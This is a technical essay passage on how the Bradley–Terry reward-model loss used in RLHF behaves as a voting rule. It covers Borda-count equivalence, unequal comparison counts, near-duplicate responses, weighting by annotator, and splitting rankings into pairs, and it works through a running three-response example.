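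The Borda count already lacks majority consistency, and unequal comparison counts also destroy two properties it does have. The first is Pareto optimality. Suppose B+ is B with a typo corrected, and all 100 annotators rank it directly above B. They compare B+ with A, A with C, and B with C, 100 times each, and compare no other pairs. Because these three pairs form a chain, the scores can match all three tallies. B+ scores 0.04 below A, A scores 0.41 above C, and B scores 2.20 above C. B therefore scores 1.83 higher than B+, even though everyone prefers B+. B+ would have to win 23 direct comparisons with B, without losing any, to score higher.

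This is compatible with Noothigattu and colleagues' theorem that the loss satisfies Pareto efficiency, because their definition uses raw counts. The theorem applies to a and b only if a wins most of their direct comparisons and has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other response. B+ fails this condition because nobody compared it with C, so it has no wins over C. The theorem guarantees Pareto efficiency for complete ballots, but it is of little use for a dataset in which most pairs are never compared.

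Reinforcement also fails, for example when two teams of annotators, each with the same opinions as the original 100, compare different pairs. One team compares A with B and A with C, 100 times each; the other compares A with B and B with C, 100 times each. Each team's data yield the order A, B, C. The pooled data contain 200 comparisons of A with B and 100 of each other pair, a ratio of two to one, far short of fifteen to one, and B leads A by 0.22. Noothigattu and colleagues prove a similar failure for the order of a single pair, which they consider sensible. In their example, two datasets each favour a over c by 6 to 4, but each also contains a 100-to-1 result, c over b in one and b over a in the other. When the datasets are pooled, those two results together imply c over a and far outweigh the 6-to-4 tallies.

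Monotonicity still holds, however often each pair is compared. One more win for a over b never lowers a or raises b relative to any other response. Noothigattu and colleagues call this their main result, and it gives annotators the limited assurance that a label in favour of a response cannot hurt it.

### Pairs drawn from the model

The commonest source of unequal counts is the language model itself. As Xiao and colleagues describe the standard procedure, developers sample both responses in a pair from the model as it stands after instruction tuning. If the model produces response a with probability π(a) and the two draws are independent, then n(a,b) is proportional to π(a) · π(b). Dividing the general condition by π(a) leaves

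Σ_b π(b) · σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b π(b) · p(a,b).

Adding ½π(a) to both sides, to account for a's comparison with itself, makes the left-hand side a single increasing function again. Responses therefore rank by their average win rate against an opponent drawn from the policy. This is a Borda count that gives more weight to opponents the policy produces more often.

In the example, A beats B under this rule when π(A) + π(B) is more than 30 times π(C), which means that C makes up less than one sample in 31. That matters for developers who train in rounds. Suppose the starting model produces A, B and C equally often. The first reward model favours B, and fine-tuning with β = 0.1 leaves C with a probability of about two in a million. If the developer now collects fresh comparisons from the fine-tuned model and fits a new reward model to those alone, A leads B by 0.04. Fine-tuning the original model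 on the new rewards would produce A about 60% of the time and B about 40%. (The developer would need a very large second dataset to detect a 51–49 majority, because the fine-tuned model produces A in fewer than 2% of samples.)

It seems reasonable for a response that users will never see to stop affecting the choice between two that they might see. But the result then depends on the model's history, so two developers who start from different models can end up with different winners even if they consult the same annotators.

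The weighted count also assumes that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. If one comes from a new model and the other from an old one, the number of times a pair is compared is no longer proportional to a product of one weight per response, and no single set of opponent weights describes the rule. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that when the draws are correlated, standard RLHF can fall arbitrarily far short of the best achievable average utility.

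### Filtering and active selection

Developers also change the counts by choosing which comparisons to keep. A filter that keeps only pairs on which annotators clearly agree would remove A against B, where they split 51 to 49, and B would then lead by 1.79. Discarding ties also reduces the number of comparisons for close pairs.

Some theory supports collecting pairs with clear winners. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) recommends collecting well-connected comparisons between responses separated by large margins. Its error bound shrinks as the connections improve, and a large margin makes a pair easier to rank correctly even when the scores are somewhat off. But the bound assumes that the data come from a Bradley–Terry model, in which A's and B's results against C are enough to predict how A fares against B. When annotators fall into camps with different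 preferences, those results are not enough, and the direct comparison of A with B, which a margin filter discards, is the only evidence that a majority prefers A.

Active selection works in the opposite direction because it directs more comparisons to the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain. One example is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies. Its candidates are models rather than single responses, but it fits the same Bradley–Terry loss. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site concentrated votes on models of similar strength. The paper's proposed rule picks each pair with probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for that pair's win rate. In the example with A, B and C, a selector would make A the winner if it used more than 15 of every 17 comparisons on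 A against B.

In a simulation based on 213,576 past votes, active selection needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates to a given precision, and random selection needed 6,800. For the Bradley–Terry scores, active selection needed 16,400 votes and random selection needed 17,200, a much smaller reduction. A developer who only wants scores therefore gains little from active selection and has to correct for the unequal counts afterwards.

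### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in different words, so a dataset that compares every pair of texts equally often may still count one idea many times. This is the problem that clone independence addresses.

Suppose the list contains A, C and 30 paraphrases of B, with annotators evenly split between any two of the paraphrases. If every pair is compared equally often, A now finishes ahead of every copy of B. B had led because it beat C heavily, but C is now only one of each copy's 31 opponents, so those wins count for less. This differs from an ordinary election, where similar candidates take votes from one another. Adding a single paraphrase of C would put the copies of B back ahead of A.

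*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes a loss that prevents this. It represents each response as a point in space, for instance by an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near one another. The weight w(a) of response a is the share of the space that lies closer to a than to any other response in the data. The loss multiplies the term for each pair by w(a) · w(b) and uses the share of annotators who prefer each response, so how often a pair is compared does not affect the loss. Scores follow a Borda count in which each opponent counts in proportion to its weight.

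In one illustration, responses at three corners of a unit square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) reduces the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The copy and the original share the remaining 0.42, which is only slightly more than the original had alone.

For any tolerance, however small, adding a response close enough to an existing one changes no existing reward by more than that tolerance, and the new response's reward stays within the tolerance of its neighbour's. The researchers prove that the standard loss does not satisfy this guarantee, which is stronger than classical clone independence because it covers every response's reward and not only the winner.

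It assumes that the recorded shares match those of the whole population, which takes many comparisons of every pair, and that each annotator's utility changes only gradually with distance in the embedding. The second assumption is less likely to hold in practice. Two medical answers that differ in a decimal point may have nearly identical embeddings, yet annotators would value them very differently if only one gives a safe dose. The method would still have them share the weight of one opponent.

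Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small case study with a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward, but art overtook them when the researchers added near-copies to the dataset. With the weighted loss, the averages barely changed. The researchers say the study shows that near-copies can cause this failure, but doesn't measure how often they do. Each description appeared in only one comparison, which is typical of real data but far from what the theorem requires. The researchers suggest grouping similar responses first and treating each group as one candidate.

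Resisting clones also doesn't ensure that the weights are right. Under this loss, A beats B if C's region covers less than one thirty-first of the space, and B wins otherwise. Somebody has to define the space of possible responses and choose how to measure distance within it. Procaccia and colleagues used a cube in the embedding space and report similar results for other choices, but the choice could determine the winner in a close contest.

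### Reweighting votes by how often a pair appears

A simpler method corrects for unequal sampling but not for clones. It weights each comparison by 1/P, where P is the probability that its pair appears. Each vote on a pair that appears 15 times as often then gets one-fifteenth of the weight, so all pairs have the same expected total weight. In the example with 1,500 comparisons of A with B and 100 of each other pair, the correction changes the tie back to a lead of 0.41 for B.

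*Chatbot Arena* gives this formula and states its target, a score based on a uniform distribution over pairs of models. This score amounts to a Borda count over models, by the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues.

The site, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, still reweights battles. On 23 July 2025, it announced an improved scheme in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. New models start with few votes, and retired models can collect no more. Giving large weights to rarely seen pairs makes scores noisier, and the site reported wider confidence intervals and more ties under the new scheme. The changelog lists no further change to this weighting up to 26 October 2026. Since May 2026, the fit has also included terms for two biases in votes from converted direct chats, one of them a preference for the model on the left.

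The reweighting lets the site set its sampling probabilities for other purposes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy dated 30 April 2026, says that sampling is typically uniform but may favour new and leading models, and that scores "remain unbiased" whatever the sampling probabilities. That is a fair description if the goal is to give every pair of models equal weight, which is not necessarily the right goal. The leaderboard lists some models twice, with and without extended reasoning, and a company with many listed variants supplies many of the opponents used to score other models. Models that do well against that family gain from every new variant. The clone-robust weights would instead divide influence among similar models.

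Language model developers would find this correction harder to apply than Arena does. Arena has a limited list of models, so each pair can collect many votes. Any particular paragraph-long response is extremely unlikely to appear, so dividing by its probability would produce enormous weights, and the same two responses will almost never be compared again. Grouping responses, as Procaccia and colleagues suggest, would make the probabilities manageable, but developers would have to decide which responses count as the same.

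Weights also cannot replace comparisons that nobody made. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), published before the July 2025 change, reported that Arena had silently retired many models and argued that the retirements made its rankings less reliable. Reweighting can even out the votes a retired model received, but voters will never compare that model with those released after its retirement. The fit must estimate those results from shared opponents, just as it estimates an 86–14 victory for B over A when only C connects them.

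## Does each annotator get one vote, or each comparison?

Even when annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, so that the standard loss ranks by Borda count, some annotators make many more comparisons than others. The loss gives each comparison one vote, so these annotators have more influence on the ranking. Suppose the ten annotators in the running example who rank A over C over B each submit ten times as many comparisons as each of the other 90. A then replaces B as the winner, and C ranks slightly above B, although 90 of the 100 annotators prefer B to C.

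### Two averages

Let annotator i make n_i comparisons, with N comparisons from m annotators in all, and let L_i be the mean Bradley–Terry loss on annotator i's own comparisons. Per-comparison averaging gives every comparison the same weight:

(1/N) · Σ_i n_i · L_i.

Per-annotator averaging takes the mean within each annotator first and then across annotators:

(1/m) · Σ_i L_i.

An annotator who labels n_i of the N comparisons has n_i/N of the influence under per-comparison averaging and 1/m under per-annotator averaging, where m is the number of annotators. To equalise the shares, a developer can weight each comparison by 1/n_i, or repeatedly pick a random annotator and then a random comparison from that person. Each annotator's mean has to be taken over the whole dataset, because most annotators may appear only once in a small batch, where the two averages would barely differ.

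Procaccia and colleagues assume in their formal model that a randomly drawn annotator answers each query, so everyone makes roughly the same number of comparisons and the choice of average hardly matters. It matters a lot in the example, where the ten compare every pair ten times and the other 90 annotators compare every pair once, giving the ten 100 of the 190 votes on each pair. In a real dataset, the extra comparisons would involve similar responses to similar prompts.

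| Weight of each of the ten | A's wins | B's wins | C's wins | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (per-annotator averaging) | 111 | 139 | 50 | B, A, C |
| 2.4 | 139 | 139 | 64 | A and B tie |
| 10 (per-comparison averaging) | 291 | 139 | 140 | A, C, B |

A needs much less than a tenfold advantage. It wins as soon as each of the ten counts for more than 2.4 ordinary annotators.

Extra comparisons shift the tallies only if the people who make them hold different opinions from the rest. Let x_i be 1 if annotator i prefers A to B, and 0 otherwise. Then

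A's share of comparisons − A's share of annotators = cov(n, x) / mean(n),

where cov(n, x) is the covariance between how much people label and what they prefer. In the example this is 0.441/1.9, or 0.23, which turns a 51% majority for A into 74%. If volume had nothing to do with opinion, the covariance would be zero on average. But when a handful of people supply most of the data, it can be far from zero by chance.

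### How unequal are contributions in practice?

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, reports that when the company reviewed its crowdworkers, roughly 20 of them accounted for about 80% of the data. The researchers treated all comparisons as having equal weight. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, drew about half of its data from the five busiest of 56 contractors. (That data included written demonstrations as well as comparisons.)

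A useful summary is the effective number of annotators, 1/Σ(n_i/N)², which equals m when everyone contributes equally and falls as contributions become more concentrated. In the running example it is 33, although 100 people took part. For HH-RLHF it was at most 31 at the time of the review, however many other people contributed, and for WebGPT it was at most 18.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI took at most roughly 200 prompts from any one customer, so a few customers couldn't dominate the set of prompts. But it averaged the loss over rankings, so contractors had more influence the more rankings they completed.

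A large pool of volunteers doesn't solve the problem. More than 13,000 people contributed to the open dataset in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), but a few power users supplied a significant share of it. The website awarded points for completed tasks and had leaderboards, which probably made the imbalance worse. The paper warns that the dataset likely over-represents the values of its most active contributors.

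Newer datasets vary in how unevenly annotators contribute. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators from five countries completed a median of 26 conversations (67 comparisons) each. The busiest completed 249, nearly ten times the median and close to the ratio in the running example. *3D Arena* (2025), a website where visitors vote on computer-generated 3D objects, reports a median of 8 votes per user and a mean of 15.2, and describes this as broad engagement without a few "super voters". Still, the 3.7% of users who cast more than 50 votes must account for at least 12% of the total.

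*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used fewer than 20 trained annotators to produce its human labels. Those labels make up only a few percent of the final training pool, but the paper attributes most of the performance gain to human effort. Averaging per annotator could give each of these annotators an equal vote, but the votes would still come from fewer than 20 people.

Developers can instead equalise contributions when they collect the data. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people for six conversations each. Some did more or fewer, so the researchers also released a balanced subset. The number of ratings per person varies even in a balanced set of conversations, because participants rated responses at every turn and chose to talk for between 2 and 10 turns.

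Researchers can also concentrate the votes among fewer annotators when they shrink a dataset. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 response pairs labelled by 227 annotators. Its method needs many comparisons from each person, so the researchers simulated smaller datasets by adding one annotator's comparisons at a time until they reached the target size. A tenth of the data selected this way would come from roughly 23 people, while a random tenth of the comparisons would include most of the 227.

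### Anonymity and duplicate accounts

Per-comparison averaging violates anonymity, because the result can change when two annotators swap opinions. Suppose one of the ten prolific annotators swaps opinions with one of the 40 who rank B, C, A, and each still makes as many comparisons as before. B's wins rise from 139 to 157 and C's stay at 140, so B moves back above C. Five such swaps would make B the overall winner.

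The plain mean fails this test even though it ignores annotators' names. Treating annotators equally requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person, and some datasets omit that information. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, contains combined scores without annotator identities, so nobody can apply per-annotator averaging to it.

Knowing who made each comparison is still not enough if people judged different pairs. Suppose one annotator compares A with B and a second compares B with C. If the first ranks A, B, C and the second ranks C, B, A, both labels go against B. If they swap rankings, both labels favour B. Giving each person equal weight doesn't change either result, since each made one comparison.

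Per-annotator averaging can change the winner by changing how much each pair counts. Suppose 85 annotators compare only A with B, and 15 annotators with the same mix of opinions compare all three pairs. A is then compared with B 6.7 times as often as either other pair is compared. This is below the fifteen-to-one ratio at which A overtakes B, so B wins under the plain mean. Per-annotator averaging gives each of the 85 single comparisons three times the weight of a comparison by the other 15 annotators, which raises the ratio to 18 and makes A the winner.

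One way around this is to estimate a full ballot for each person. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) fits a small personal reward model to each annotator's comparisons, uses each model to rank the same candidate responses, and counts one ranking per juror. Each personal model is a weighted mixture of a few shared reward functions, so it needs few comparisons per person. But Freedman trains the shared functions on a loss summed over all comparisons, so annotators who contribute more comparisons can still have more influence over which differences of opinion the jury can express.

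Per-comparison averaging does have one advantage over per-annotator averaging. If a person spreads the same labels over several accounts, the plain mean doesn't change, whereas per-annotator averaging gives each new account a vote. If each of the ten divides 30 comparisons among ten accounts, the dataset appears to contain 190 annotators with three comparisons each, and A wins by the same 291 to 139 as before, though three accounts each would be enough for A to win.

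No weighting based only on label counts can satisfy both requirements. Let f(n) be the total weight of an account with n labels. Splitting an account leaves its total weight unchanged only if f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all a and b, which forces f(n) = n · f(1), the per-comparison rule. Equal voices require f to be constant. A compromise such as f(n) = √n gives each of the ten 3.2 times the weight of anyone else, which is still enough for A to win. It also rewards splitting, since a person who divides their labels evenly among four accounts doubles their weight.

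The better choice therefore depends on whether extra labels or extra accounts are easier to produce. A company that pays contractors knows who they are, so duplicate accounts are a small risk. The risk is greater on an open website. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) cites research in which attackers significantly changed Chatbot Arena's top rankings with a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million. Its own method finds votes whose removal would change a ranking, and in one case removing 0.003% of the votes was enough. Honest users are hard to count too. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) studied WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that identifies users only by a scrambled internet address. Some people share an address and others use several, so the researchers grouped similar conversations from addresses in the same location to estimate which ones came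 from the same person.

### What equal weights cost in precision

Giving comparisons unequal weights makes estimates noisier. If every comparison is an independent draw with the same amount of noise, a weighted mean is as precise as a plain mean of

(Σw)² / Σw²

comparisons. Survey statisticians call this the effective sample size. In the example, per-annotator averaging gives 90 of the comparisons on each pair a weight of 1 and the other 100 a weight of 1/10. The effective sample size is 100²/91, or about 110 of the 190.

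Giving each person equal weight can shrink the effective sample size much more when the comparisons are as concentrated among a few annotators as they are in real datasets. Suppose 20 people make 4,000 comparisons each and another 100 make 200 each, so that the 20 supply 80% of the data, as in HH-RLHF. Equal weight per person reduces the effective number of comparisons from 100,000 to about 28,500. The plain mean uses all 100,000, but its effective number of annotators is only 31 out of 120.

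Whether comparisons or annotators are the scarcer resource depends on why labels differ. Let τ² be the variance between annotators' underlying opinions about a pair, and s² the variance between repeated labels from one person. The mean of n labels from one annotator then varies around the population's average opinion with variance τ² + s²/n. If volume is unrelated to opinion, the most precise estimate weights each annotator by

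1 / (τ² + s²/n).

When people don't differ (τ² = 0), each annotator's weight is proportional to n, and per-comparison averaging is best. When people differ but never contradict themselves (s² = 0), everyone gets the same weight. If the two variances are equal, an annotator who compares a pair ten times should count 1.8 times as much as someone who compares it once. This ratio is below the threshold of 2.4, so B would win the running example.

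The plain mean makes good statistical sense if annotators are interchangeable. It is much harder to defend if they consistently disagree, because one person's thousandth label then adds little information about what everyone else thinks.

### Evidence on who supplies the labels

Few studies directly compare the two averages on the same preference data, and *OpenAssistant Conversations* calls for more research on the effect of uneven contributions. The clearest measure of how much the choice can matter comes from usage data, not preference data. In WildChat, 2% of the users who wrote fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When *AI Fiction in the Wild* kept only one conversation per user, fiction's share of the dataset fell from 34% to 7.1%.

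Evidence from InstructGPT is more reassuring. OpenAI divided its annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the held-out annotators' preferences, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on. Changing the balance of annotators within that pool would therefore probably have made little difference on typical prompts. But OpenAI had screened these annotators partly for agreement with its own researchers, and a small average difference doesn't rule out a different winner when annotators are closely divided between two responses.

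Kirk and colleagues found larger effects in a more varied pool. They drew random groups of participants, picked the chatbot each group rated highest on average, and measured how well that choice suited the wider population. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to favor a chatbot that served people poorly. This is a concern for datasets whose effective number of annotators is 18 or 31, although Kirk and colleagues chose between 21 existing models and did not train a reward model.

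Federated learning, in which several clients train a shared model without pooling their data, has to make the same choice. Its standard algorithm weights clients by how much data they hold. Two papers on federated RLHF instead treat each demographic or opinion group as one client and give more weight to groups whose preferences the model has served badly so far. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a group with an alignment record of h gets a weight proportional to e^(1−h), so records of 0.9 and 0.5 lead to weights of 40% and 60%. *APPA* (2026) updates such weights at every reinforcement learning step and reports that this balances fairness and overall alignment better than fixed weights or a rule based only on the worst-served group.

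These results suggest that adaptive weights can help neglected groups, but they don't show how equal weights compare with weights based on data size. Treating each group as a client with equal weight also makes groups equal, rather than people. A member of a group of 100 then has ten times the influence of a member of a group of 1,000, and splitting a group in two gives it an extra client, much as splitting an account does for a person.

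### Should everyone count equally?

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) calls it striking that so few people have so much power over how language models behave, and suggests democratic or jury-based principles for weighting their input. How many labels someone submits depends largely on their working speed, pay and free time, none of which seems a good reason to give them a larger say.

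One argument for per-comparison averaging is that volume partly reflects trust, since developers choose whom to keep employing. Anthropic reviewed its most prolific crowdworkers and kept working with those it selected. But it judged them mainly on the sophistication and variety of their conversations, not on their labels, and these workers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. A developer that wants to give trusted annotators more weight can do so openly rather than through volume.

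Expertise is a good reason to weight annotators unequally when a question has a correct answer. Suppose annotators err independently, and annotator i is right with probability p_i. By Bayes' rule, the vote most likely to be correct gives each annotator a weight of log(p_i / (1 − p_i)). Someone who is right 90% of the time then counts as much as about five people who are right 60% of the time. No such formula exists for questions of taste, which have no correct answer.

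The effect of annotators' expertise on the result depends on how fine the distinctions are. *Whose Gold?* compared crowdworkers with screened experts who judged the same pairs in MultiPref. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs but produced identical rankings of six language models. The same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so the choice between experts and crowdworkers probably matters more for training than the six-model ranking suggests.

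Another plausible reason to give some people less weight is that their votes are less reliable. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) estimated that if 10% of the votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset were careless, two of the three models it examined could move by five places. A single careless vote looks the same as an honest choice between two similar responses, so the paper suggests looking for careless users instead.

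Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find them. They show users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If a fraction p of the population prefers the stronger model's response, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

½ + η · (p − ½).

An attentive user (η = 1) matches the population, and a careless one (η = 0) chooses at random. The method estimates η from each user's history and trains only on labels from users whose η is above a threshold. Separating attentiveness from the gap between the models requires extra information, because a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive to a small gap (p = 0.6) or mostly careless about a large one (p = 1, η = 0.2).

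The drawback is that annotators who consistently disagree with the expected ranking can look careless. Suppose the stronger model produces B and the weaker one produces C. A filter that looked only at B and C would discard the ten annotators who prefer C to B as inattentive. All ten also prefer A to B, so removing them would reverse the majority on that pair, with B beating A by 49 to 41. Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that the stronger model's average win rate is the same for every user, and they suggest grouping users when it isn't.

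Checking people against their own earlier answers is fairer to minorities. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting people whose ratings vary widely when there is no plausible reason for a preference. They acknowledge that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" will pass this test, even if the developer meant "informative".

Other methods weight each comparison instead of each person. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a weight of 1 gives the ordinary DPO loss, ½ makes the comparison irrelevant, and 0 treats it as a vote for the opposite response. The method relies on most comparisons being reliable and corrects the minority that don't fit. This is sensible for accidental clicks, but when annotators really disagree, it could count some of the ten votes for C over B as votes for B over C, which is worse for those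 annotators than losing their votes.

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) weight comparisons so that the reward model performs best on a small, trusted target dataset. They trained on about 155,000 votes from Arena users and used labels on science, mathematics and coding questions as the target. The learned weights reduced the loss on new questions of that kind by 15% compared with equal weights. This is strong evidence for weighting comparisons when qualified people or automatic checks can supply trustworthy answers. On contested questions, though, the people who label the target dataset would in effect decide whose votes count.

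Matching the annotators to the population requires another set of weights. If a group makes up 10% of annotators but 30% of the population, survey researchers would typically give each member a weight of 3 and everyone else a weight of 0.78. If the ten annotators who rank A, C, B were such a group, A would win, as it would for any population share above about 21%. The correction reduces the effective number of annotators from 100 to 69. It also relies on the strong assumption that ten people represent their whole group.

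Matching the population does not guarantee that a minority is well served. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, chatbots chosen by 100 white Americans suited the US population slightly better on average than those chosen by 100 representative Americans, but they suited non-white participants worse. InstructGPT's developers suggested that annotators from a minority group might deserve extra weight when a text disproportionately affects that group. An annotator's weight would then vary from prompt to prompt, which neither standard average allows.

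## What happens when rankings and ratings are split into pairs?

An annotator who ranks nine responses supplies 36 comparisons, while one who ranks four supplies only 6. Annotators can therefore gain influence by ranking longer lists as well as by ranking more lists. The developer also chooses which pairs to take from each list, which can change the winner. In the running example, B wins if the developer takes every pair, but A wins if the developer only pairs each annotator's first choice with the other two responses.

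### Long lists and short lists

All-pairs expansion turns a ranking of K responses into K(K−1)/2 comparisons. If every comparison had equal weight, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided the loss on each ranking by K(K−1)/2, which gives every ranking the same total weight. Lambert says developers usually do this, putting all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaging them so that prompts with more responses don't dominate the loss.

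InstructGPT's researchers had two other reasons, unrelated to voting, for treating all pairs from a prompt as a single batch element. When they shuffled the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response in a list of nine appeared in eight separate updates. Grouping the pairs also saved computation, since the reward model had to process each response only once. Grouping by itself does not change the voting rule, because the total loss has the same minimum however a developer batches the pairs.

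Comparisons from one ranking also contain less information than the same number of independent comparisons. Once an annotator has ranked a above b and b above c, the comparison of a with c adds nothing. If K responses are equally good, the estimated gap between two scores has (K + 1)/3 times the variance it would have if all the comparisons were independent. A ranking of nine therefore contains about as much information as 11 independent comparisons, and a ranking of four about as much as 3.6. The most precise weighting would give the ranking of nine three times the weight of the ranking of four. This falls between the two simple options, though few developers seem to use it.

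The division would make no difference if the reward model could score the responses to each prompt separately and everyone ranked the same responses to that prompt. Multiplying a prompt's loss by a constant does not change which scores minimize it. In practice, prompts share the model's parameters, so a prompt with more weight has more effect on how the model scores responses to similar prompts.

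Dividing can also change the result for a single prompt if annotators rank lists of different lengths. Suppose the 40 annotators who rank B, C, A also see six more responses and put them all at the bottom. Without the division, the extra responses have no effect on A, B and C, and B still wins. With the division, each comparison from these 40 annotators has a weight of 1/36, compared with 1/3 for everyone else, and A wins easily. Giving every ranking equal weight can therefore reduce annotators' influence on the result when they judge more responses.

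If only one annotator ranks the responses to a prompt, expanding the ranking into all its pairs preserves that person's order. Pairs taken from one complete ranking can never form a cycle, although Xiao and colleagues treat InstructGPT's pairs as labels that could. The choice of pairs matters when rankings conflict, whether for the same prompt or for prompts that the reward model treats alike.

### Different losses on the same ballots

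The table applies six losses to the running example's 100 rankings.

| What enters the loss | B against A | A against C |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | B leads by 0.41 | A leads by 0.90 |
| First choices only | A leads by 0.04 | C falls without limit |
| Best against worst | B leads by 1.39 | C falls without limit |
| Worst against each of the others | B leads by 1.39 | A leads by 0.22 |
| Neighbours in the ranking | B leads by 0.21 | A leads by 0.57 |
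| Full ranking (Plackett–Luce) | B leads by 0.57 | A leads by 0.49 |

All pairs give the Borda result derived earlier. A loss on first choices ignores everything below the top of each ballot. It usually takes the softmax form

−log( e^r(first choice) / Σ_c e^r(c) ),

where the fraction is the model's predicted probability that an annotator picks this response from the whole list. The loss is smallest when these predictions match the actual shares of first choices, so each score is the logarithm of the number of first choices, plus a constant. This is plurality voting, and A wins by 51 to 49. C has no first choices, so the optimiser can keep lowering its score indefinitely.

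Pairing the first choice with each of the other responses and applying the Bradley–Terry loss gives exactly the same scores. In these pairs, a beats b as many times as a is ranked first, and b beats a as many times as b is ranked first. The logarithms of the first-choice counts fit all of these tallies at once. A developer who pairs the "chosen" response from each list with all the rejected ones is therefore also running a plurality vote.

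If more than half of the annotators rank a response first, plurality voting always elects it, while the Borda count may not. But plurality voting is vulnerable to vote splitting, which is a serious weakness when a dataset contains many near-duplicates. If the list contained a paraphrase of A and three of A's 51 supporters preferred the paraphrase, B would win by 49 votes to 48.

Keeping only the best and worst response from each ballot leaves 40 comparisons that favour B over A, 10 that favour A over B, and 50 that C loses. C never wins, so its score again has no lower limit, although 50 annotators rank it second.

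If annotators mark only the worst response and the developer pairs it with each of the others, the rule elects the response that the fewest people rank last. A is last on 40 ballots, B on 10 and C on 50, so B wins. The scores depend only on last places, so ranking a response first helps it no more than ranking it anywhere else above last.

The Plackett–Luce model, named after Robin Plackett and Duncan Luce, extends Bradley–Terry to complete rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks a favourite from the whole list, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. The probability of the ranking a, b, c is

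e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b) + e^r(c)) × e^r(b) / (e^r(b) + e^r(c)),

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. At the minimum, the predicted number of times that annotators pick each response equals the number of ballots on which it isn't last. These counts are 90 for B, 60 for A and 50 for C. If the three values of e^r sum to one, the solution is about 0.52 for B, 0.30 for A and 0.18 for C.

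These numbers are also the model's predicted shares of first choices. Under the model, 18 annotators would put C first, but none do, so a single set of Plackett–Luce strengths describes these annotators poorly.

Unlike the all-pairs loss, the Plackett–Luce loss depends on more than the pairwise tallies. The alternative set of ballots given earlier has the same tallies but gives B the most first choices. With those ballots, B's lead under the Plackett–Luce loss falls from 0.57 to 0.47, and the winner under the first-choice loss changes from A to B.

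### When do pairs recover the right scores?

Statisticians call splitting rankings into pairs *rank-breaking*. They mainly ask whether a method is *consistent*, meaning that its scores approach the true ones as the number of rankings grows. This assumes that true scores exist and that annotators' rankings follow a known model, usually Plackett–Luce.

Pairs taken from the same ranking are dependent, but this alone does not make the fitted scores wrong. Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that a ranks above b in a complete ranking is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). The average all-pairs loss is a sum of separate terms for each pair, so the scores that minimize it depend only on these probabilities, not on how the pairs vary together. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, show that the fitted scores make each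 response's average predicted rank equal its average observed rank. This is equivalent to the Borda condition, because a response's rank is one plus the number of responses that beat it.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that the all-pairs loss and the Plackett–Luce loss both recover the true reward if the model is right and the reward is a linear function of known features. With enough data, however, the dependence between pairs makes the all-pairs loss less precise. To reach the same precision as the Plackett–Luce loss, it needs about 14% more rankings for nine equally good responses and about 6% more for four. This difference is small, which supports InstructGPT's choice of the all-pairs loss on statistical grounds.

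Some other ways of choosing pairs are inconsistent even for complete rankings. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, proved that an estimator that solves a set of equations built from the pairs is consistent when it uses all pairs, or only the pairs between one position and every position below it. It is inconsistent when it uses only neighbouring pairs, unless all the responses are equally good. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, show that the Bradley–Terry loss is consistent if and only if the developer pairs the response at a given position with every response below it, at equal weight. This weight may differ from one position to the next.

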